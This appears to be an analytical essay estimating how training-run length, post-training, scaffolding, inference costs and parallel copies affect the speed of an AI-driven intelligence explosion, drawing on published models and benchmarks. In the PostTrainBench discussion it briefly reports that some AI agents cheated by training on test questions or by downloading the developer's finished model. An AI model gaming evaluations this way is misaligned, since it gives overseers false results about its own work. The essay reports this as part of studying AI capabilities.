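Engineers can divide the work of an update among chips in several ways. They can give each group of chips its own copy of the model and a share of the batch, the data the network processes between updates. They can also split the arithmetic inside each layer, or put different layers on different chips. Some networks contain many sub-networks that each handle some of the tokens, and engineers can spread those across chips too.

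The simplest way to keep more chips busy is to use a bigger batch. A bigger batch gives a more accurate estimate of the slopes, but the benefit runs out. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use an approximate formula for how much one update reduces the error:

reduction = maximum reduction / (1 + n/b)

Here b is the batch size and n measures how noisy the slopes are. If b equals n, the update achieves half of the maximum benefit. A batch ten times as big achieves 91%, so ten times the work brings less than twice the benefit.

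*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses an empirical rule that puts the largest efficient batch at about 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of tokens in the whole run. For 15 trillion tokens, this gives a batch of about 36 million tokens and a run of about 420,000 updates. These figures are rough because the paper applied the rule only to runs of up to 152 billion tokens. If the rule holds, a run on ten times as much data can use a batch only about three times as big, so it needs about 3.4 times as many updates in sequence.

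The chips also have to wait for each other. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate a minimum delay of about 9 microseconds per matrix multiplication. A network with 100 blocks of layers needs 400 of these in sequence for every update, two per block in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so each update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. On their assumptions about batch size and data, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 4.6 million updates, so it takes at least about four and a half hours.

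Nobody could get near that in practice, because it would take a vast number of chips that spent most of their time idle. Moving data becomes the bottleneck well before that point. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a three-month run on H100s starts to waste a lot of its computing power above about 10²⁸ operations. In their simplified formula, the largest efficient run grows with the square of the time available, so a run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times smaller, could finish efficiently in a tenth of the time, or about nine days. They warn that the formula could be off by a factor of 100 in the size of the run, and so by a factor of ten in its length. Even so, theory gives little reason to think a run of this size must take months.

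A shortage of data could make training take much longer. Min trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights repeatedly on the same text, and got the best results from smaller batches than developers normally use, which means more updates. Min extrapolated to a model with 70 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text, and found that getting close to the best possible result would take about 214 passes through the data, or 340 million updates. At 2.1 seconds per update on about 6,000 chips, that would take 22.6 years. In Min's simulation, eight times as many chips made this run only 3.75 times as fast, and adding more after that didn't help, although the simple formula suggests that 100,000 chips could do the same arithmetic in under nine months. Min calls the 22.6 years illustrative, and no company would wait that long. It would use bigger batches or stop early, and accept a somewhat worse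 model.

Big clusters also break down often. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that even if each network link lasted five years on average, a job on 100,000 chips would have its first failure within half an hour. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, but still spent over 90% of the time training. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a later job on about 32,000 chips that spent 95% to 97% of its time training. At that size, failures lengthen a run by only a few per cent.

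Keeping it that low gets harder as clusters grow. The 32,000-chip job had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. With eight chips to a server, the same rate would mean about 29 a day on 100,000 chips. *FFTrainer* (2025) notes that re-establishing communication between 2,048 chips can alone take 1,000 seconds, and 29 such pauses would waste eight hours a day. Some faults are also hard to find because they corrupt the arithmetic without stopping the run. In the 32,000-chip job, engineers traced 37 interruptions with numerical causes to seven machines, and their investigations took from several hours to several days. AI could probably shorten such investigations, though not the delays between chips.

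Reinforcement learning also involves waiting, because the model has to finish an attempt at a task before the training program can score it. Suppose an attempt takes 200,000 tokens and the model produces 100 tokens a second, so that each attempt lasts 33 minutes. If each of 1,000 updates needs a fresh round of attempts, the training takes 23 days. Extra chips mostly let the model make more attempts at once, rather than finish each one sooner. Developers can reduce the wait by updating the weights while long attempts are still going on, but the model then learns partly from what an older version of it did. The wait is worst for AI research, the skill that matters most here. To practise it from start to finish, a model would have to run experiments, and an attempt that includes a day-long experiment lasts at least a day.

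An AGI would also have to start with roughly the chips its developer already had, unless it could rent or steal others. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* tentatively estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time between deciding to build and having the chips.

### The rest of a generation

The generation time also includes the work before and after the main run. Before it, developers have to collect and clean the data, or generate some of it with other models. Companies rarely publish how long this takes. It need not add much delay, since developers can prepare data for the next model while the current one is training.

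Companies also test new ideas on small models. A test that uses a thousandth of the computation of a 10²⁶-operation run takes about three days on 1,000 of the chips in the first example, so a company with 100,000 chips could run a hundred of these tests at once. Researchers need the results of one round of tests to plan the next, so the rounds have to run one after another. Five rounds would take about two weeks, plus the time people or AIs need to think about the results. These tests can overlap with the previous model's main run, but then the two have to share chips.

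Post-training can start only after pretraining has produced a model, and it used to be short. In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 54 days pretraining its V3 model on 2,048 chips. Post-training V3 took so little computing that the same chips could have done it in under three hours. DeepSeek then turned V3 into a reasoning model, R1-Zero, with about eight days of reinforcement learning on 512 chips. Companies have since put much more computing into post-training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5 than to train the earlier GPT-4.5, because it focused on doing more post-training on a smaller model. A successor made only by post-training an existing model further doesn't need a new pretraining run.

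Evaluation and deployment can take longer than training. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* puts the gap between preview and full release at 12 weeks for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and almost 17 weeks for o3.

But an intelligence explosion doesn't need a public release. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can put an improved AI to work on its own research almost immediately. Developers can also test partly trained versions during a run, leaving only the final checks for the end. A company could skip even those, and would be most tempted to when progress was fastest.

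Only the stages that need the new model's weights have to happen in sequence. Pretraining has to come before post-training, and both have to come before the new model can take over the research. AI could do much of the other work faster, and the better it gets at that work, the larger the share of each generation's development time spent waiting for the training run.

### How long companies choose to train

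In July 2025, Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI looked at 38 large language models released since 2020, each among the five largest of its time. Their training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Emberson and Edelman expected this growth to stop around 2027, because a run of more than about nine months would no longer make economic sense.

Suppose a company wants the best model it can have by a certain date. A longer run does more operations, but it has to start earlier, with worse algorithms and worse chips. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and that chips do 1.35 times as much for the same money, so that waiting a year makes the same spending go about 4.05 times as far. A run of T years is then worth

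T × 4.05^(−T)

This is largest when T = 1/ln 4.05, or 0.715 years (8.6 months). That matches Epoch AI's central estimate, which has a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If training times kept growing at 1.4 times a year, they would reach the limit in May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI still gave these figures in early December 2026.

The best length for a training run depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Chan and colleagues use a more recent estimate that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, or grows about 6.3-fold a year. Putting that into the same formula shortens the best run to 5.6 months. If AI made algorithmic progress ten times as fast as Epoch AI assumes, the best run would last about a month. Long runs make sense when progress is slow, so today's run lengths are a poor guide to the delay during an intelligence explosion.

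The formula simplifies by assuming that a run uses only the chips and methods its developer had on the first day. Developers can add chips partway through, as Epoch AI notes, and use new methods in post-training. Both make a long run less of a disadvantage than the formula implies.

People often give three months as the length of a frontier training run. Chan and colleagues write that training runs "can currently take 3 months or more", citing Emberson and Edelman, and they consider these runs the most significant of the slow processes that might hold back an explosion. They also mention two ways to reduce this delay, repeatedly improving the same model through post-training and making training more efficient, but they don't know how far either could go. Three months is a reasonable figure for a company's largest run, but the arithmetic doesn't rule out shorter runs that are still useful.

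### Three models in four months

In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a report on AI research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The report was mainly about how much AI was speeding up that research, but it also included dates for three unreleased models, identified by codenames. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October, according to The Indian Express. The average gap between finishing one model and the next could therefore be anywhere from about two weeks to two months.

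Anthropic finished these frontier models about a month apart, but each may have taken longer than a month to train. A company that divides its chips among three runs of three months each, and starts them a month apart, will finish a model every month. Anthropic may also have made one or more of these models by continuing to train an existing one, which could take much less time than starting again. The dates alone don't show which of these happened, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's report before publication.

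If three-month training runs were staggered so that a new model arrived every month, the generation time, from one AI to the AI it helped to design, would still be at least three months. A model that finished in July could help to design one that started in August and finished in late October. It would be too late to help design a model that had started in June, though it could help with that model's post-training.

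The first step after AGI could be much shorter than that. A company that trains models on overlapping schedules may already have the next one half trained when it finishes the first AGI. People and weaker AIs would have designed that model, so the AGI wouldn't have built it from scratch. But it could be considerably more capable than the AGI, and it might be ready within weeks.

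## Gains that need no new large training run

An AGI might get much better at research without a large training run. Its developer could train the same model a little further, build better scaffolding around it, let it think longer about each problem, make it cheaper to run, or run more copies of it. Companies already do all of these, and none has to take as long as pretraining a new frontier model. If such gains were large enough and kept coming, an explosion would be only a little slower even if the second premise were true.

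### Putting the gains in one unit

A better prompt and a better way of checking answers are hard to compare because they help with different tasks. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to express such gains as training compute. Suppose a model trained with C operations scores 60% on a maths test, and 70% with a calculator. If a model without a calculator would need C′ operations of training to score 70%, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the calculator helped as much on this test as five times the training compute would have.

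Davidson and colleagues used published results instead of running their own experiments, so many of their figures are rough lower bounds. Most of the techniques they studied had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Any extra training a technique needed typically took less than 1% of the original run's compute.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time training cost | Cost of running the model |
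|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting it to think step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Agent scaffolding that delegates, keeps notes and learns from mistakes | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |
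| Training on human examples and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

A cluster that took three months to pretrain a model can supply 0.1% of that compute in about two hours. The gains look very large by comparison. If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as in the estimate that Chan and colleagues use, a fivefold gain equals about ten months of progress in training methods, and a twentyfold gain about 19 months.

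But a calculator helps only with calculation, whereas more pretraining helps with almost everything. InstructGPT is an extreme case, with a huge gain on one kind of task and none on others. Researchers also can't simply multiply the gains together, because thinking step by step and checking the answer may fix the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues cited cases where researchers had successfully combined techniques, but didn't know how large the total gain could get or how the gains would change in bigger models.

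Companies have since built most of these techniques into their products. Reasoning models such as o1 and R1 learned to think at length during post-training, and a current model usually comes with a browser, a way to run code and agent scaffolding. An AGI would have all of this from the start, so any further gains would have to come from new techniques. The 2023 survey is good evidence that improvements needing no large training run were easy to find when few people had looked for them, but it's much weaker evidence about how many are left.

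### Training the same model further

Post-training can take hours for a small round of fine-tuning or weeks for a big round of reinforcement learning. Frontier companies publish little about how well AI does this work on their own models, so most of the public evidence comes from small models.

The standard test is *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). It gave AI agents a small pretrained model, a benchmark to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on a single H100 chip. The agents had to find their own data and write their own training code. The test used four pretrained models, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, and seven benchmarks covering maths, science, coding, tool use, writing and health advice.

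The models averaged 7.5% before any post-training and 51.1% after their developers had post-trained them. The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%. This is less impressive than it looks, because the models scored 18.1% without any post-training when the researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt. On narrow tasks, agents sometimes beat the developers. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading the developer's finished model instead of training their own.

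Scores have risen quickly since that paper came out in March 2026. *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports November results for one of the four models, Qwen3-4B, on a revised version of the test with six benchmarks. The untouched model scored 15.5 and the developer's version scored 61.2. Claude Fable 5.1 trained the model to 53.7, and GPT-6 Astra trained it to 50.8. The best agent closed about 83% of the gap, compared with 36% in March, although the two figures cover different tests and models. Fable's version beat the developer's on writing, health advice and coding, but scored 25 on competition maths, where the developer's scored 53.

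Catching up with a finished product is easier than advancing the frontier. The agents can look up methods that are known to work, and some use a larger model as a teacher. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger model used as a teacher in 10 of the 28 runs by the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and in published runs by Claude Fable 5 on the writing and health tests. An AGI trying to improve itself would have no stronger model to learn from.

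Results from larger models are a better guide. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes a system that post-trained a model with 30 billion weights for a public competition. In each round, eight identical agents edited the training recipe and data, launched the training, fixed failures and tested the results. One agent reran the baseline to measure how much scores varied by chance, while the other seven each tried a different kind of change. The agents carried no memory from one round to the next. After four rounds their model scored 0.86, against a top score of 0.87, and ranked eighth among about 4,000 entries. In *EvoTrainer* (2026), agents ran reinforcement learning for maths, coding and software engineering, and got results that matched or beat those from recipes human engineers designed.

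AI can do competent post-training, but at some point it stops improving. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 3,557 pairs of consecutive training experiments from 1,338 PostTrainBench runs. The agents changed their basic strategy in only 74 pairs, or 2.1%. In the rest, they adjusted details such as the learning rate. Different agents had different habits and kept to them whatever the task.

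Lim and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.6 a research journal, a library of training know-how and a second AI to review its results. With this help, Claude closed 75% of the gap to the developer's model on three benchmarks, compared with 49% without it. Over several rounds of review, Claude accepted all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions about details but none of the 21 about changing strategy. When a person told Claude to change strategy partway through a run, the result was up to 17 points better than when it continued on its own.

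That looks like a fault in the agent's judgement, and such faults may not last. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes scaffolding that makes an agent draw up a list of strategies from over 300 research papers and change one part of the training at a time. With the same model, GLM-5.2, this raised the PostTrainBench score from 31.7 to 39.0. The agent switched strategy 37.5% of the time, up from 9.5% with ordinary scaffolding.

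Developers can also post-train a model to be better at post-training, which is closer to the feedback loop that an explosion needs. Gao and colleagues recorded frontier models training smaller models on 281 tasks, and kept 324 of the best sessions. Fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model on these sessions raised its PostTrainBench score from 13.1 to 30.0. Zheng and colleagues also fine-tuned GLM-5.3 on records of 350 complete training projects, leaving out the agent's poorer decisions. Its score rose from 36.6 to 48.2, although the training records overlapped with one of the six benchmarks.

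A cycle like this might take a day or two, including collecting the records and fine-tuning a small model on them, because Gao and colleagues capped each recorded session at five hours and a company could run all the sessions at once. But they note that they didn't have the improved model train a better version of itself. Until someone does that for several rounds, nobody will know whether the second round adds as much as the first. SEAL, the system that writes its own training data, showed gains over two rounds, but on a much narrower task.

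Reinforcement learning also works best where a program can check the answer. An AGI could keep practising maths and coding this way for a long time. Choosing a good research direction would be much harder to practise, because the results may take months to arrive and depend on many things besides the choice itself.

### Better scaffolding

An AI that rewrites its scaffolding can use the new version as soon as testing is done. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) describes a typical procedure. One agent attempts a batch of tasks, a second picks out the failures, a third groups the errors and proposes changes to the scaffolding, and a fourth tests the changes and accepts only those that help. The underlying model stays the same. The procedure needs tasks with known answers, which limits its use for research on open questions.

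The choice of scaffolding can matter a lot. In Rank and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% on PostTrainBench in OpenAI's own scaffolding and 7.7% in an open-source alternative, though Claude Opus 4.5 did equally well in Anthropic's scaffolding and the open-source one. Zheng and colleagues list later results in which Claude Opus 5 scored 39.9 in one scaffold and 50.2 in another. About half of that difference comes from the coding test, where the model being trained in the lower-scoring setup ended with the same score it started with, which suggests that better scaffolding sometimes helps by preventing a wasted run rather than by improving the agent's decisions.

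The largest recent jump was on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in the standard setup and 99% with a new adapter between the model and the games, according to the ARC Prize announcement quoted in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI reported 99.9%. The model's weights were the same, so it must already have had most of the ability that it didn't show in the standard setup.

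The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), doubts that this kind of gain could sustain an explosion. He notes that the loops by which AI could improve AI range from seconds for redesigning scaffolding to months for better pretraining and decades for a new way of making chips. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An unchanged model that kept redesigning its own scaffolding might make some improvements, but Ord expects that it would soon run out of them.

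The evidence mostly supports Ord. New scaffolding seems to help most when the old scaffolding was hindering the model, and an obstacle can be removed only once. After the jump to 99% on ARC-AGI-3, only one point was left to gain on that test, though that is partly because scores are capped at 100%.

*FreeEvolve* (Kong, Hui and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the claim. Agents followed written instructions on how to search for improvements to other agents' scaffolding, which raised scores on four benchmarks by 13.6 points on average. Kong and colleagues then improved the instructions too, judging each version by the new agents it produced. This added another 6.9 points over the original instructions, and some of the benefit carried over to new settings. But a few more points from one further level of improvement is still far from growth that feeds on itself.

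Human history gives some reason to doubt Ord's view. Human brains have changed little in the past few thousand years, but writing, mathematics, laboratories and computers have made people far more capable. Those are all scaffolding in a broad sense, and people haven't run out of improvements yet. The comparison is imperfect because people learn. Ten years of study change a physicist's brain, whereas an AI with fixed weights has to reread its notes each time. It could still build up an excellent library of notes and programs, but taking full advantage of that library would probably require post-training on it.

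Ord's argument also leaves room for one large jump. An AGI might improve its scaffolding in its first few days and become considerably better at research. This would be a serious problem for anyone who assumed that earlier test results still held.

### Thinking for longer

A developer can let a model think longer about a problem, or try it many times and choose the best answer. This takes no preparation. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

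1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and five hundred give 99%. Repeated attempts help only if something can recognise the right answer. A proof checker can do that for formal proofs, and a timing test can for faster code. If the attempts are proposals for a research programme, someone may have to read all five hundred.

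The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the model has the same blind spot each time, p is zero for that problem and more attempts don't help. Lim and colleagues found something like this in their post-training runs. On grade-school maths, the agent made about 90% of its improvement in the first half of its token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On competition maths, the agent used roughly 14 million extra tokens and the trained model solved one more problem, which could have been luck. The agent had used the extra thinking to refine a strategy that it should have dropped.

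Long reasoning takes time as well. At 100 tokens a second, a train of thought of 10 million tokens takes about 28 hours. A developer can run many attempts in parallel, but each uses chips that could have run another copy of the AI on a different problem. If the AI needs a hundred attempts at each step, the same chips can work on only a hundredth as many problems at once.

A developer can make the gains from longer reasoning last by collecting the answers that passed a check and training the model on them, so that it needs fewer attempts to reach such answers. The improved model can then repeat the process on harder problems. Combining longer reasoning with post-training seems to me more likely to keep producing gains than either would alone, at least in fields where answers are easy to check.

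### Cheaper inference

If an AI finds a way to run itself with half the computation, its developer can run twice as many copies on the same chips. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, is an early example of this kind of work. In AlphaEvolve, Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system builds on the best ones.

AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also sped up an important piece of Gemini's training code by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, Gemini was helping to train its own successors. But a 1% cut to a three-month run saves only about 22 hours, which is worth a lot of money at Google's scale but is far from an intelligence explosion.

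Code that performs the same arithmetic faster can go into use within hours, because it leaves the model's answers almost unchanged. The chip's peak speed limits the gain, so a cluster running at 40% of its peak can become at most 2.5 times as fast. To go further, engineers have to reduce the arithmetic itself, for example by storing the weights with fewer digits or by training a smaller model to imitate the larger one.

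Those methods have been very effective. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of reaching a given level of ability has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Part of that fall came from better hardware, and much of the rest probably came from training new, smaller models that matched older, larger ones. So we shouldn't expect an AGI to become 900 times cheaper to run in its first year, let alone its first week, just by improving its code.

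### More copies

Once a company has one AI that can do a researcher's job, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. This is the most immediate effect of AGI, and it requires no improvement to the AI itself.

Chan and colleagues estimate how many that would be. They put OpenAI's capacity at about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which stands in for a researcher's working day. Dividing one by the other gives

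10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

or about 20 million researchers. Since the tokens needed for a day's work are uncertain, Chan and colleagues allow a range from 50,000 to 5 million, which gives between 2 million and 200 million. Frontier companies currently employ thousands of researchers.

If each copy writes 100 tokens a second, 10¹³ tokens a day is enough to run about 1.2 million copies at once, not 20 million. Each would do about 17 days' work every 24 hours. That speed matters because a fast copy can get through a chain of reasoning that many slow copies could not divide among themselves.

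The estimate is generous in some ways. It assumes an expert-level AI takes about as much compute to run as today's models, and that the company stops serving customers and puts all this capacity into research. Agents may also need more tokens than the benchmark suggests. Lim and colleagues' figures imply that their agent used about 22 million tokens in a ten-hour run on grade-school maths. At that rate, 10¹³ tokens would cover about 450,000 runs a day. The two counts may not be comparable, since an agent's total can include text it reads as well as writes, and reading takes less compute. Even so, 450,000 is about a hundred times the staff of a company with a few thousand researchers.

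AGI could multiply a company's research labour on its first day, before it had trained any successor. The increase would be smaller if slightly weaker models had already been doing most of the work. Even a hundredfold increase in labour wouldn't necessarily speed up progress by as much.

The copies would tend to have the same ideas. In the runs that Lim and colleagues studied, OpenAI's Codex agents began with the same training method 89.5% of the time. A thousand copies with that habit would mostly repeat each other's experiments. A developer can assign them different approaches, as *A-Evolve-Training* did with seven of its eight agents, but someone still has to think of them.

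Making more attempts also doesn't make up for poor judgement. Gao and colleagues found that 112 of GPT-5.4's 586 training attempts improved on what came before. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made only 202 attempts, but 98 of them were improvements, and its final score was higher, at 36.4 against 26.2. Chan and colleagues similarly note that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. If that is true of AI research, a better successor could be more useful than millions of extra copies of the first AGI.

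The copies would compete for chips too. If the company in the example had another 100,000 chips for experiments and divided them equally among 20 million researchers, each would get about seven minutes a day on one chip. Most would have to work on theory, code or other people's results.

Finally, some research problems have to be solved in order, and hardware can run only so fast. Taken literally, the usual models of research imply that infinite labour would produce infinite progress in finite time, which these limits rule out. Economists have tested the models on growth of a few per cent a year. Chan and colleagues, citing the economist Philip Trammell's 2026 paper *The bounded parallelizability of R&D*, warn that the models may fail for very large workforces.

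Suppose a research project takes people 100 days. They spend 80 on work that copies of the AGI could divide or speed up, and 20 waiting for experiments that each depend on the last. Unlimited copies could shrink the 80 days to almost nothing, but the project would still take about 20 days, so it would be only five times as fast. The copies could reduce the waiting by trying more variants in each round, or by finding quicker experiments that give the same information. A better researcher might skip several rounds by correctly guessing the results of the first few.

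## How retraining changes models of an intelligence explosion

Extra copies, better scaffolding and more post-training could make an AGI much more productive soon after it arrives. For this to grow into an explosion, the improvements have to keep coming faster. Each one gives the developer more research labour for finding the next, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas. Economists have a standard model of these opposing effects, and several researchers have applied it to AI. The simplest versions leave out training runs, so in them a better method makes every copy of the AI more productive as soon as someone thinks of it.

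### Better researchers against harder ideas

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) explains the race with a small example. A company has a fixed stock of chips and one AGI, which writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to run an AGI on half the chips, so after two months the company can run two AGIs.

Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two AGIs need three months to write six papers, and four AGIs need four and a half months to write 18. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress fizzles out.

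Now suppose the later doublings take only 3 papers and then 4.5. These doublings would take the AGIs 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and if every later doubling did the same, the company would have infinitely many AGIs after eight months. Ideas still get harder to find, but progress speeds up because the number of papers needed for each doubling rises more slowly than the number of AGIs writing them.

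The general model replaces the number of AGIs with software quality, A. An improvement doubles A if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies on the same chips would. In the form that Chan and colleagues use,

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ sets how much extra researchers help, so doubling E makes progress 2^λ times as fast. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of A makes the next doubling 2^β times as hard.

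Once AI does all the research, labour grows in proportion to software quality, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(1/A) × dA/dt = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises. The returns to research effort, r, are defined as λ/β, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. In Eth and Davidson's example, r is about 0.6 when progress fizzles and 1.7 when it explodes.

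Progress can still be quick when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in ten months. They guess that this is roughly as fast as the best AI systems improve now, and it would happen without any new chips. If r were 3, the first five doublings would take 30, 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

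### How large r is

The most relevant estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, they compared growth in the number of published papers, a proxy for research effort, with growth in software efficiency. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models.

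The uncertainty is large. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, and those for the other two fields run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71. Eth and Davidson list similar estimates for other kinds of software, from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. On the whole, these estimates favour acceleration but don't rule out a fizzle.

Counting papers is also a crude way to measure research. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip past layers of the network, but a count of language papers misses the computer vision work that contributed a lot to that idea. The output data are just as crude, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each field and had to assume it was constant.

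They also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and computing from 2022 to 2025. When software improves at a constant rate, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They put software growth at 1.1, growth in computing at 1.3 and growth in staff at 0.85, all as continuous yearly rates. Computing gets about two-thirds of the weight, because it takes about two-thirds of the research budget. If staff get the other third,

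r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

One method puts r for language models near 2, and another puts it just under 1. Ho and Whitfill suspect the true value is higher than such data suggest, because OpenAI also benefits from academic research, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly.

Chan and colleagues give reasons why estimates of r could be too high or too low. Past software progress happened while companies were rapidly adding chips, and some of the best ideas, such as the transformer, help much more in large training runs than in small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, r would therefore be lower than the historical data imply. But most estimates leave out post-training and scaffolding, and including them would raise r. The estimates also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, whereas the number of copies they can run depends on how much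 compute inference takes.

All of this ignores researchers' need for chips to run experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that this need could cut r to a third of the values given above. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a formula in which it limits the speed-up to about 30-fold, even with unlimited AI researchers.

### Ten times as fast in 17 months

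Chan and colleagues use these estimates to work out how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. Averaging over the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each time A doubles, the extra labour makes research 2^1.40 = 2.64 times as fast, while the next doubling becomes 2^1.01 = 2.01 times as hard. The growth rate therefore rises by a factor of about 1.31, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

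For progress to become ten times as fast, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 times, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, from the recent rate of improvement in training efficiency. The total is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The ninth doubling takes about two weeks. By then software is 512 times as good as at the start, and progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

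In the same series, infinitely many doublings would take 4.5/0.24 = 18.75 months, so software quality would become infinite less than two months after the ninth doubling, which is impossible. In reality, r would fall below 1 as software approached physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

The 17-month figure also depends on λ and β separately, and the evidence for each is weaker than the evidence for r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which is hard to believe when researchers often duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. They hope that the ratio of the two exponents is more reliable than either alone, but the speed of acceleration depends on their difference. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is only 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress 1.5 times as fast. Then β is 0.43,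 each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and a tenfold speed-up takes about 37 months.

But the assumed starting pace could be too slow. Chan and colleagues use the pace that companies have achieved with human researchers and partial help from AI. A company that suddenly had a hundred times as much research labour would presumably start faster. If it started eight times as fast, the same nine doublings would take about two months.

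### Making the training runs shorter

This process can continue even if every improvement needs a new training run, because the runs can get shorter. Eth and Davidson give the example of a 30-fold gain in training efficiency. The developer could use a factor of 3 to finish the next run in a third of the time, and the remaining factor of 10 to make the new model better.

If the first run takes T months and each later run takes k times as long as the one before, with k below 1, then infinitely many runs take T/(1 − k) months in total. With a first run of two months, the total is 20 months if each run is a tenth shorter than the last, and 8 months if each is a quarter shorter. If runs can't shrink below some minimum length, infinitely many of them would take infinitely long. Ord's theorem deals with this case.

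Shortening training runs uses up efficiency gains that could have made the AI more capable. Tom Davidson's research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) estimates the effect. Davidson's best guess is that without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or above ten.

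With retraining, each cycle consists of improving the software and then training a new model with it. To complete a cycle twice as fast, the developer must also halve the training time. One doubling of training efficiency is enough, because the developer can then train an equally capable model with half the computation. So the pace doubles after six software doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer.

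Retraining causes a greater slowdown if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. In an extreme case where the pace of progress doubles with every software doubling, retraining means that it takes two software doublings instead of one. Chan and colleagues' figures are less extreme. Their λ − β of 0.39 means that the pace doubles after about 2.6 software doublings. Retraining raises this to 3.6, and the tenfold speed-up then takes about 23 months instead of 17.

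Davidson assumes that halving the computation halves the training time on the same chips, which is reasonable for a three-month training run but not for very short ones.

### A larger delay in the spreadsheets

The same note contains a second calculation, whose result is much less favorable to a fast explosion. Davidson built two spreadsheets, one with retraining and one without. Both begin just after a developer has trained the first AGI, using 10²⁹ operations over 100 days. The stock of chips stays the same, and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025.

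In the version without retraining, better methods raise the AI's productivity at once. In the version with retraining, half the chips do research and the other half keep training the AI. Its productivity is proportional to the total effective training it has received, and operations performed with better methods count for more in that total.

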